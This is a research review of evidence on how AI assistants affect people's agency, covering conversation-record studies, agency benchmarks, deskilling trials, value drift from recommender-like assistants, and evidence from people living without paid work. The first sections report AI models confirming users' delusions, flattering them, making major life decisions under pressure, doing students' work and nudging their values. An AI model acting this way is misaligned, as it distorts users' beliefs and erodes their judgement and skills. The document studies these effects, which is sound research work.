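Citizens who keep their votes and property still need sound judgement to use them well. Researchers have looked for AI's effects on individuals in conversation records, tests of AI models and studies of people who use AI at work or school. Conversations that could severely distort a user's beliefs or choices appear to be rare, but models often take over a user's thinking when the user presses them to. The evidence on lost skills is mixed and comes mostly from small or short studies.

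### Records of conversations

The main evidence from everyday use is *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues published in January 2026. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading. A small model first removed conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic gives these rates in its summary of the study:

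| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user leaves decisions in many areas of life to Claude | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

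Users mostly asked for this kind of help. They asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, or had it write messages to a partner that they then seem to have sent unchanged. When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what they already thought, and it rarely made things up entirely.

The rates were much higher in personal conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those on health had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, the most common topic. An assistant that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a far higher overall rate than Claude, even if it behaved the same way.

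A conversation can have "potential" for harm without causing any. *Who's in Charge?* compares this potential to a patient's position with a doctor, who controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Doctors could abuse this position, but most do not. Similarly, a woman who asks Claude to write a break-up message may get exactly what she wanted to say. A transcript seldom shows what she values or what happened after she sent the message.

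Sharma and his colleagues therefore also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

Classification errors could bias the figures in the opposite direction. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but by that standard, rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. For beliefs, moderate cases are about five times as common as severe ones. If Opus wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the cases it rated as severe.

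Even a rare problem can affect many people when an assistant is widely used. If Claude's rate applied to an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. If such conversations were spread evenly across users, someone who had three conversations a day would have a 57 per cent chance of at least one in a year. They are probably spread unevenly, because the rates were highest among users who were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it. The same total could mean one such conversation each for many people or hundreds each for a few. The study cannot distinguish these cases, because it examined each conversation separately.

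Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but users who had acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. These ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train models. Sharma and his colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

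In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within personal topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot be the whole explanation. But the people who choose to rate conversations may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, which leaves personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The rise is therefore weak evidence that AI use in general became more disempowering.

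### Tests of AI models

Usage data cannot show which models support people's judgement best, because different models attract different users. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by sending the same 3,000 simulated requests, 500 for each of six behaviours, to 25 models. An AI marker scored each reply out of ten. In one test, a student asks for help working out why a statistical result keeps changing, without being told the answer. A reply that gives the answer anyway loses seven points, and one that asks no guiding questions loses four.

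| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph full of facts | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and intends to act on it | 39% |
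| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, for example, a romantic partner | 33% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25 per cent against 56 per cent for Meta's. This was because Anthropic's models tended to steer users towards conventional goals. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models scored 60 per cent and xAI's scored 18 per cent. Newer models were not always better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored 12 to 24 per cent.

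These scores depend on what the designers think agency requires. An experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question, and some people want an AI companion. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, they often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, individual raters scored 0.32 against the average of the others, and the AI marker scored 0.58 against the average rater. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the benchmark as a leaderboard or a training target.

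HumanAgencyBench also scores only a single reply, so it can miss a model giving in later in the conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) adapts HumanAgencyBench and 25 other benchmarks to conversations of up to six turns. One AI plays a user who tries to make the model fail, and another judges the result. The study tested ten models in 48,540 conversations, but did not include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

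The models avoided the harmful behaviour in 53 per cent of the conversations that tested for one. The figure was 44 per cent for agency and purpose, and only 16 per cent for learning, where harmful behaviours include doing a student's work. Models differed more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided harmful behaviours 68 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 30 per cent, but they showed helpful behaviours 75 and 59 per cent of the time, respectively.

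A test that looks only at a model's first or last reply can miss a failure in the middle of the conversation. In one case, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a stable but stagnant job against an offer in another city. The model first suggested ways to compare the two. When the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." After the user challenged this, the model said it had been too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs.

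Reviewers judged that the simulated users applied significant or extreme pressure in 71 per cent of a sample of conversations, so these failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. Neither benchmark measures effects on people. A benchmark can show that a model will write a simulated student's essay, but finding out whether students learn less as a result requires a study of real students.

### Studies of lost skills

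The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results for the examinations that the doctors still did without AI. In the three months before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the next three months, the share fell to 22.4 per cent of 648. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

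AI may not have caused all of this decline, or any of it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The study also did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and those examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The decline remained after adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, but its margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it.

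A Norwegian trial did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
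|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before.

The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less watchful because they were used to AI pointing things out, without losing the ability to find growths themselves. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations an average of 17 months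 after their first, so extra practice could have hidden a loss. A comparison group that never used AI would have revealed such a loss.

Relying on AI may also prevent beginners from acquiring a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group on mathematics practice problems, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose version gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers did 127 per cent better than the control group on the practice problems and about as well on the exam.

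Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among 52 software developers who were learning to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without, and did not finish their tasks significantly faster. Both trials covered short periods of learning, so they cannot show whether the students and developers who used AI would have caught up later.

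Randomised trials have also tested how people respond to AI advice. *Who's in Charge?* cites one by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in which people readily followed AI advice on personal matters but were no better off in the long run. It also cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that talking to a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else.

Losing a skill doesn't always reduce a person's agency. Sharma and his colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. A skill matters more if people need it to notice AI's mistakes, to cope when AI is unavailable or to work out what they want. For example, doctors who could no longer recognise an adenoma could not tell when the AI had missed one.

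### How an obedient AI could change what people want

An AI might erode agency even if it always did what its user wanted, because people's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, which increasingly include AI. A system that learns to satisfy its user can therefore succeed either by doing what the user wants or by changing what the user wants into something easier to provide. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that most safety research instead treats intentions as fixed, so that the AI only has to discover and follow them.

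Suppose an AI assistant recommends restaurants. By chance, its user enjoys the first two Italian meals, so it suggests more Italian restaurants. The user gets to know Italian food, starts asking for it and stops considering anything else. Each suggestion is honest and matches what the user wants at the time, but the user ends up choosing from a narrower range because they happened to enjoy two early meals. The same process could affect someone's choice of career or political party, where it would matter much more.

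Mitelut and colleagues simulated this process with AI systems that are truthful and never coerce anyone. The systems learned by trial and error, and after every result they updated their estimate of how good each option was. Small random biases grew over repeated recommendations. When the AI could also affect people's values, it changed those values drastically, even though its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences.

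A weak influence that always pushes in the same direction can shift someone's views more than stronger, random ones. Suppose a person's views receive 1,000 random pushes of size 1, in either direction. Most of them cancel out, leaving a typical shift of about 32. If AI adds a push of only 0.1 each time, always in the same direction, those pushes add up to 100.

This result depends on the other influences cancelling out. In real life, family, friends and experience also influence people steadily, often steering them away from a bad idea. The simulations therefore show that an honest and obedient AI could change people's values, but not how often real ones do. An assessor would need to measure how strong and consistent an assistant's influence is compared with these other influences.

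Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI that follows people's intentions will not protect their independence if the AI can gradually change how much they value independence. They also point out that people can feel in control when they are not, so a survey asking users whether they still make their own decisions would be poor evidence. They propose giving the AI a separate goal of preserving agency, which it cannot trade away for greater user satisfaction.

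Developers can already build simple versions of this. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a system that chooses among possible replies using a score that rewards helpfulness and support for autonomy and penalises dependency and coercion. It scored higher than systems trained with ordinary methods, without becoming less supportive. But the tests were mostly automated and do not show whether users' intentions stayed their own over months of use.

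### How AI could improve people's choices

People also make poor choices without AI, because they are impatient, overlook options or do not understand a contract. Ludwig and colleagues argue that personalised AI could help people choose as they would after careful reflection. Agrawal and colleagues list five functions that such a system could have. For someone choosing a pension, they might work like this:

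- **Personalised diagnostics:** the AI notices that she tends to put off saving.
- **Choice translation:** it converts percentage fees into the monthly income she would lose.
- **Search assistance:** it finds plans she did not know about.
- **Outcome mapping:** it shows what each plan could pay her at 70.
- **Implementation support:** it sets up the payments once she has decided.

Ludwig and colleagues call this "first-person" paternalism, because the standard is what she would want on reflection. In "third-person" paternalism, someone else decides what is good for her.

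Some evidence supports their optimism. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths with AI, and the Turkish students who received hints practised far more successfully without doing worse in the exam. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction lasted. But AI's persuasiveness can also make beliefs less accurate, so a study should check both whether AI changed users' beliefs and whether the new beliefs are true.

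Ludwig's proposal and Mitelut's warning conflict over whether an AI can learn what people want on reflection without influencing the answer. Suppose the pension saver tells the AI that she wants to retire early, but after a year of its advice she wants to work until 70. She may have come to understand her finances better, or the AI may have talked her out of her goal. Her satisfaction would not show which of these happened. It would help to know what she wanted before she used the AI, why she says she changed her mind, and whether she still agrees with her new plan after some time without AI.

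### A one-year randomised trial

A longer experiment could test both possibilities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from human-like AI, also calls for controlled studies that follow people over time, because it is not yet known how an assistant's design affects what users delegate to it. For example, researchers could recruit 3,000 people who are starting office jobs and assign them at random to three groups of 1,000:

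1. The first group gets an ordinary AI assistant for work and personal decisions.
2. The second gets the same model with instructions to ask for the user's own view first, give hints before answers and leave important decisions to the user.
3. The third gets no assistant and receives a payment for avoiding AI where possible.

Comparing the first group with the third would measure the overall effect of an ordinary assistant. Comparing the first two groups would show how much of any harm a different design could prevent. Researchers would need to measure several outcomes, since an assistant could improve people's decisions while weakening their skills:

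| Outcome | How to measure it | Sign of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | New writing and analysis tasks without AI, marked by people who do not know who was in which group | Lower scores than the group without AI |
| Ability to judge advice | A mixture of sound and faulty AI recommendations | Participants accept more of the faulty ones |
| Quality of choices | Major decisions compared with priorities that participants wrote down at the start | More decisions that conflict with those priorities or that participants regret |
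| Aims | Priorities at the start and end, with reasons for any change | Priorities within a group become more alike, and participants cannot explain why theirs changed |

The tests without AI should take place at the start, after six months and after a year. Everyone should then go without AI for four weeks and take another test. If AI users do badly on the first day but catch up within those four weeks, they had probably got out of the habit of working alone. If the gap remains, they have probably lost a skill or never acquired it. The third group would show how much people improve through practice alone, which the Norwegian trial could not.

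If 800 people remained in each group, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 2 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points.

Keeping the groups separate would be difficult. If 30 per cent of the third group secretly used AI and 10 per cent of the first group ignored their assistant, the two groups would differ in AI use by only 60 percentage points. A true effect of 10 points would then look like 6 points. Researchers should log AI use where participants consent, but compare everyone by their original group, because people who don't follow their assignment may differ from those who do.

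Many participants would also have used AI before the trial. For them, joining the third group would mean giving it up, so the trial would partly measure the effect of stopping. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording earlier use, dividing heavy and light users evenly among the groups, and reporting results separately for each type of user.

People who struggle without AI may be the most likely to leave the third group. Those who remain would then be unusually capable, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. Researchers should pay people to take the final tests even if they have left the trial, and check how much the result could change under different assumptions about those who still don't take them.

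Using one model for a year would keep the treatment constant, but the model would be out of date by the end. Updating it would mix the effects of several models. Researchers could instead enrol a new set of participants every three months and give them the latest model. Comparing the effects across sets could then show whether newer models were better or worse for their users.

Even a trial of this size would reveal little about the most severe harms. At Claude's rate, 1,000 people who each had three conversations a day would have about 840 conversations a year with severe potential to distort beliefs, but a handful of participants might account for most of them. An ethics committee would probably also exclude people in a mental health crisis, who may be at the greatest risk. Researchers would instead have to follow existing users over many conversations, with their consent, and interview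 them about what they did afterwards.

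## Learning from people who already live without paid work

Trials with AI users cannot show how people would live if AI took their jobs. The closest evidence comes from people who already live without an ordinary job, or who could afford to. Chan and colleagues reviewed studies of five such groups and matched each to a possible future with AI. The last column of the table gives one way each comparison could mislead.

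| Group | Similar AI scenario | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | AI displaces some workers, who cannot find new jobs | Most unemployed people today can expect to work again |
| Lottery winners | AI makes people rich enough to stop working | Winners can keep their jobs if they want to |
| Retirees | People live for decades without work | Most retirees chose to stop, after a full career |
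| Gulf citizens in government jobs | The state guarantees everyone a job | Foreign workers do much of the other work |
| Financially dependent spouses | People depend on the state or on AI companies for what they need | Spouses usually care about each other |

Across these groups, whether people chose to leave work matters more for their wellbeing than whether they work. Dependence on a provider is a separate problem, because it can reduce people's agency even if they chose it and are happy.

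### Losing a job against one's will

Poor health can cause people to lose their jobs, so simply comparing employed and unemployed people would be misleading. Studying plant closures avoids much of this problem, because healthy and productive workers lose their jobs along with everyone else. Browning and Heinesen, whose work Chan and colleagues cite, studied closures in Denmark and found that job loss raised the risk of death by 79 per cent in the year it happened. The risk was still 11 per cent higher 20 years later. If 2 in 1,000 similar workers would normally die in a year, a 79 per cent rise would bring that to between 3 and 4.

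Denmark has a generous welfare system, so replacing some of the lost income clearly does not prevent all of the harm, but it probably helps. Riumallo-Herl and colleagues found that plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe, perhaps because public support already provided that protection. Attitudes to work also differ between the US and Europe, so welfare may not explain the whole gap.

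How much harm researchers find from unemployment depends on what they measure. Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but their average mood over a day can be about as good, because they spend more time on leisure and many people do not enjoy working. Researchers who measured only mood could therefore miss most of the harm.

These studies are a good guide to the early effects of AI if it displaces some workers while most keep their jobs. The harm could last longer than it did after past closures, because unemployment does more damage the longer it continues and AI may eliminate some occupations permanently.

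### People who can afford to stop

Between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery winners in several American and Swedish studies kept working. Average prizes ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones. Many winners worked fewer hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave instead of quitting.

Some of these winners could not really afford to stop working. A prize of $400,000 spread over 25 years is only $16,000 a year before any investment returns. The American evidence is stronger because the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, though a few huge prizes could have raised that average.

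Cesarini and colleagues used the lottery as a natural experiment. Chance decides which players win, so differences in how much winners and other players later work should be due to the money. Winners worked less, giving up roughly $11,000 in earnings for every $100,000 they won. However, people who play the lottery may differ from those who do not. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, note that players tend to have higher incomes and be more willing to take risks than the people a guaranteed income would target.

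Evidence from lottery winners suggests that many people would want to work even if AI made them rich, but it can't show what happens when people want to work and no employer needs them.

### Retirement and the importance of choice

In large American surveys, more than 90 per cent of retirees are satisfied with their lives. Wang followed people through retirement and found that wellbeing changed little for about 70 per cent, fell and then recovered for 25 per cent, and steadily improved for 5 per cent. No group had a lasting decline, but the samples included only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring.

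Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel that illness, an employer or family duties forced them to retire. They have poorer physical and mental health than people who retired by choice, even after researchers adjust for earlier health, income and type of job. Ciciolla and colleagues found a similar pattern among mothers. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than those who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home.

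Averages for all retirees can hide this. Suppose 75 of 100 retirees chose to stop working and stayed as satisfied as before, while the other 25 were forced to stop and each lost one point of satisfaction on a ten-point scale. Average satisfaction would fall by only a quarter of a point. If AI forced all 100 out of work and they reacted like those 25, the average would fall by a full point.

The evidence on choice is weaker than the evidence on plant closures, because nobody has randomly assigned people to leave work willingly or unwillingly. People who are unhappy in retirement may also be more likely to remember it as forced, and mothers who enjoy being at home may come to say they prefer it.

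Social expectations also affect how people feel about being without a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb studied unemployed Germans who reached retirement age and became pensioners. Their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. They had not chosen to lose their jobs, but once they retired, others no longer expected them to have one. They could also stop looking for work, which may explain part of the improvement.

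Retirement can harm people in ways that satisfaction surveys do not measure. Rohwedder and Willis compared countries whose retirement policies lead people of the same age to retire at different rates, for reasons unrelated to their memory. They found that early retirement caused significant drops in cognitive ability, and later studies in the United States and Britain had similar results. A government that offered early pensions to workers displaced by AI might keep them happy while their mental abilities declined.

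### What work provides besides money

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda proposed that a job provides five benefits besides pay: a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a purpose shared with others. She thought that unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these. David Fryer replied that the main harm comes from losing income, because poverty stops people from planning their lives. Creed and Macintyre tested both theories on unemployed Australians. Financial strain was the best predictor of low wellbeing, but status, daily structure and shared purpose also predicted wellbeing.

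*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh that separated the effects of work from those of income. Each of the 745 participants received paid work, the same value in cash, or neither. Work improved wellbeing far more than cash did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. An earlier version (2021) reported that cash alone brought no improvement and that the benefits of work were concentrated among men. People in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill their time, so the gap between work and cash may be smaller elsewhere.

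People can also get these benefits outside a job. In studies of older people, volunteering for as little as an hour a week is associated with greater life satisfaction and better health, with little added benefit beyond two hours. Hobbies may also protect mental health and slow cognitive decline. But healthier people are more likely to volunteer, which could explain some of the association. Retirees also already have the status of a completed career, so volunteering might do less for a 25-year-old who has never had a job.

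More income does not reliably give people a sense of purpose either. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson (2025) shows that life satisfaction rises with income within and between countries, but that people in poorer countries are more likely to say their lives have purpose. This difference disappears after adjusting for how religious people are. In a Japanese government survey, people's sense of having something to live for was more closely related to volunteering and community life than to income.

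### Guaranteed jobs

The state can also provide work directly. In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. Across Arab countries, public-sector employees report being happier than private-sector employees. That may be because their jobs are secure and well paid, with light workloads. A government with less money could not offer the same conditions.

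A recent Austrian experiment gives better evidence on the effect of the job itself. In the 1930s, Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, a town where most residents lost their jobs when its only large factory closed. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated a programme that from 2020 to 2024 offered a job to everyone in the same municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. They matched 62 participants in pairs, randomly chose one of each pair to start four months earlier, and compared the two groups while the second was still waiting.

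The early starters had higher incomes, more structure in their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose and recognition. Most of these gains continued in later years. Long-term unemployment in the municipality almost disappeared, with no sign that the new jobs had displaced existing ones. Everyone who received an offer after the initial training accepted it.

These jobs were real projects for the local community, fitted to each participant's needs. People might value a guaranteed job less if they knew that a machine could do it better and that the state had created it only to keep them busy.

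### Depending on a provider

Someone can leave work by choice and still lose agency later, if their income depends on what Pettit calls another's favour. Combining choice with dependence gives four situations that a single category of "people without work" would hide:

| | Nobody can easily withdraw the income | A provider can withdraw the income |
|---|---|---|
| Left work by choice | A retiree with a legally protected pension | A parent who stays at home and lives on a partner's wage |
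| Left work unwillingly | A laid-off worker with large savings | A laid-off worker who lives on a relative's help |

Sayer and colleagues' research on marriage shows why the right-hand column matters. Women with jobs had their own income, which gave them a way to leave. They were more likely than women without jobs to leave a marriage they were unhappy in, but no more likely to leave a happy one.

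The harm from financial dependence may appear only when the support ends. Lin and Brown found that after a divorce past the age of 50, women's standard of living fell by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent. Some of these women had jobs when they divorced, but years at home had left gaps in their careers. Women's lower pay may also explain part of the difference between women and men, so that difference does not measure the effect of dependence alone.

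Gulf citizens faced a similar problem as a group after the oil price fell in 2014. Governments tried to move them into private jobs, but many were used to higher pay than private employers offered and lacked the skills those employers wanted. When people protested subsidy cuts, the authorities often responded with repression.

### Experiments with regular cash payments

Chan and colleagues left out basic income trials because most participants still work. These trials are still useful for studying whether a regular income gives people more control over their lives. *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026) compares basic income with job guarantees and treats individual autonomy as central to how such programmes affect recipients.

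Two large trials gave different answers:

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment for three years | €1,200 | $1,000 |
| Participants | 107 recipients and 1,580 others | 1,000 recipients and 2,000 others, who got $50 a month |
| Employment | No detectable change | Participation in the labour market fell by 4.1 percentage points |
| Wellbeing | Higher throughout, and 18 months after payments ended | Higher in the first year only |

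*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that payments in the German trial raised an index of mental health and wellbeing by 0.38 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person ahead of 65 per cent of the comparison group. Recipients also felt more autonomous, by 0.32 standard deviations, and spent more time with friends. The companion study, *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found a small shift towards part-time work, which could have been due to chance.

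Vivalt and colleagues report that American recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week and used the time mostly for leisure. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that employment fell among recipients under 30 but did not change significantly among older ones. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found that the payments hardly changed who made decisions within households, so having one's own income for three years may do little to alter an established relationship.

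Bohmann and colleagues offer several reasons for the different results. All the German recipients lived alone when they joined, while American recipients shared the money with an average of two other people, which left about $333 each. The Americans were also poorer and had less public support, so they may have spent more of the money on necessities. The Germans saved about €450 a month more than the comparison group, or about €16,000 over three years, which may help to explain why their wellbeing stayed high after the payments stopped.

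Smaller trials do not settle whether a guaranteed income affects employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) identifies 30 randomised American trials with results on employment. On average, payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest trials they reduced it by 3.2 points. Half of the trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and dropout averaged 37 per cent in the trials where the researchers could calculate it.

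None of these trials tested lifelong dependence. Recipients knew when the money would stop, and most kept a job or could look for one. The German payments were also guaranteed for three years, so recipients did not have to please the charity that funded them. Their greater sense of autonomy therefore does not show how people would feel if a government could cut their payments at the next budget.

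### Women after household automation

Stevenson compares AI with the machines that took over much of women's unpaid work in the twentieth century. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food saved a lot of labour, but at first they did not free much time. People began to expect cleaner homes and more elaborate meals. In 1965, American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together do now.

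Many women also felt that the remaining work had lost its purpose, a feeling Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963. She proposed that women find new roles in education, public life and paid work. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the century. Stevenson expects AI to have a similar effect in offices, raising expectations before it frees time and making skilled workers feel superfluous even if incomes rise.

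Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, points out that as women took on new roles and their economic position improved, their average life satisfaction fell, both among mothers with jobs and among those at home. Marinescu suggests that new norms required women to succeed at work and at home at once. If AI takes people's jobs, a society could make a similar mistake by expecting them to justify their free time with impressive achievements.

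The comparison is most useful for the years when AI changes jobs without removing them. It no longer holds after that, because women could move from housework into a growing market for paid work. If AI did nearly all paid work as well, people would need roles that did not depend on an employer. The women's movement also won legal rights in those decades, so machines alone did not produce the change.

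### What carries over to mass displacement

All of these people live in societies where most adults work, which could make them either better or worse off than people displaced by AI. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel found in British data that unemployment does less psychological harm when a person's partner or many people in the region are also out of work, so the stigma might fade if nearly everyone lost their jobs. But Browning and Heinesen found that job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. The factory's closure in Marienthal in the 1930s also had devastating effects, even though most of the town shared the experience. The residents lost their incomes too, so it is unclear how they would have fared if they had not become poor.

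The groups also depend on other people's work. Workers' taxes pay for unemployment benefits and many pensions, a spouse's wage supports a family, and a lottery prize is valuable only because someone produces things to buy. AI could replace this labour and make support cheaper to provide. However, today's workers have a personal reason to keep paying, because they may need support themselves if they lose their jobs or when they grow old. The owners of an AI economy might not expect to need it.

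Finally, people are not in these groups at random. The effects of mass displacement would fall on people who would never have retired early, bought a lottery ticket or married someone willing to support them. The findings therefore carry over to different degrees:

| Finding | If AI displaces some workers | If AI displaces nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted job loss damages health and life satisfaction | Very likely to apply | Less stigma could reduce the harm, and poverty could increase it |
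| Most people keep working after a windfall | Applies while employers still need them | Shows that people may want work, but not that they could find it |
| Most retirees are satisfied | Applies best to older workers who accept an offer to leave | Little guide to young people who never had a career |
| Guaranteed jobs restore structure and status | Likely to apply, at least in small programmes | Unknown if people see the jobs as pointless |
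| Dependence makes people vulnerable | Applies | Probably stronger, because nobody could go back to earning a wage |

### A study of towns where many people stop working

The most useful new study would separate the effects of living among many people without paid work from the effects of poverty. Researchers could recruit 40 small towns, each with about 500 workers and 25 unemployed people. They would offer randomly chosen workers two years of leave at €25,000 a year, on condition that they did no paid work. The offer would go to 5 per cent of workers in half the towns and 40 per cent in the other half. Every unemployed person in these towns would receive the same income, whether or not they later found a job.

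The study would mainly compare unemployed people in the two sets of towns. All would have an adequate income, but those in one set would have many more neighbours who were not working. If that group were healthier and more satisfied, this would suggest that the stigma of being without a job fades when others share it. With 500 unemployed people in each set, the study could detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Employers would have to cover for staff on leave with people from outside the town; otherwise they might hire the unemployed people and spoil the comparison.

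The same study could test whether depending on a funder for income makes people less willing to criticise its decisions. A random half of recipients would have a contract guaranteeing their income for two years. The other half would know that the funder decided every six months whether to renew their payments, and would receive a final lump sum if it did not. After a year, the funder would propose an unpopular change, such as closing a sports centre it paid for, and ask recipients for their opinions. Some would answer anonymously and others under their own names. If people with renewable payments criticised the plan less when they had to give their names, and people with guaranteed payments did not, the likely reason would be the funder's power to stop the money.

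If everyone accepted, the payments would cost €275 million. That is a lot for one study, but American pilot programs paid out $481 million between 2017 and 2025, according to Corinth and Mayhew. Some people would probably decline. If half did, the share of workers on leave would be 20 per cent in one set of towns and 2.5 per cent in the other, which would make an effect harder to detect.

Participants would also expect to return to work after two years, and workers elsewhere would still produce most of what the participants bought. The study could therefore show whether attitudes to worklessness begin to change within a town, but not whether people would adapt to losing paid work permanently.

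## Tracking human influence over economies and governments

No official statistic would directly show people losing influence over their economy or government. Researchers have proposed indicators that could, but many require data that only companies hold. The easiest indicators to collect mostly measure how widely people use AI, and people can use AI heavily without losing influence.

### What to count

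Kulveit and colleagues propose separate indicators for the economy, culture and the state. One is AI's share of GDP, measured separately from labour and capital. What an AI system earns now counts as income for its owner, so a rise in capital's share of income could come from higher rents or from AI systems that run whole businesses.

AI's share would be hard to calculate. Suppose a law firm sells contract reviews for 100, pays its staff 30, pays 10 for an AI service and keeps 60 as profit. Statisticians could measure AI's contribution by the price of the service, which gives 10. They could also add whatever profit the firm makes only because AI does the work, which gives up to 70. If the AI service were free, the first method would give zero. Statisticians would have to choose one method and keep to it, because switching could change the figure more than a real change in AI's contribution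 would.

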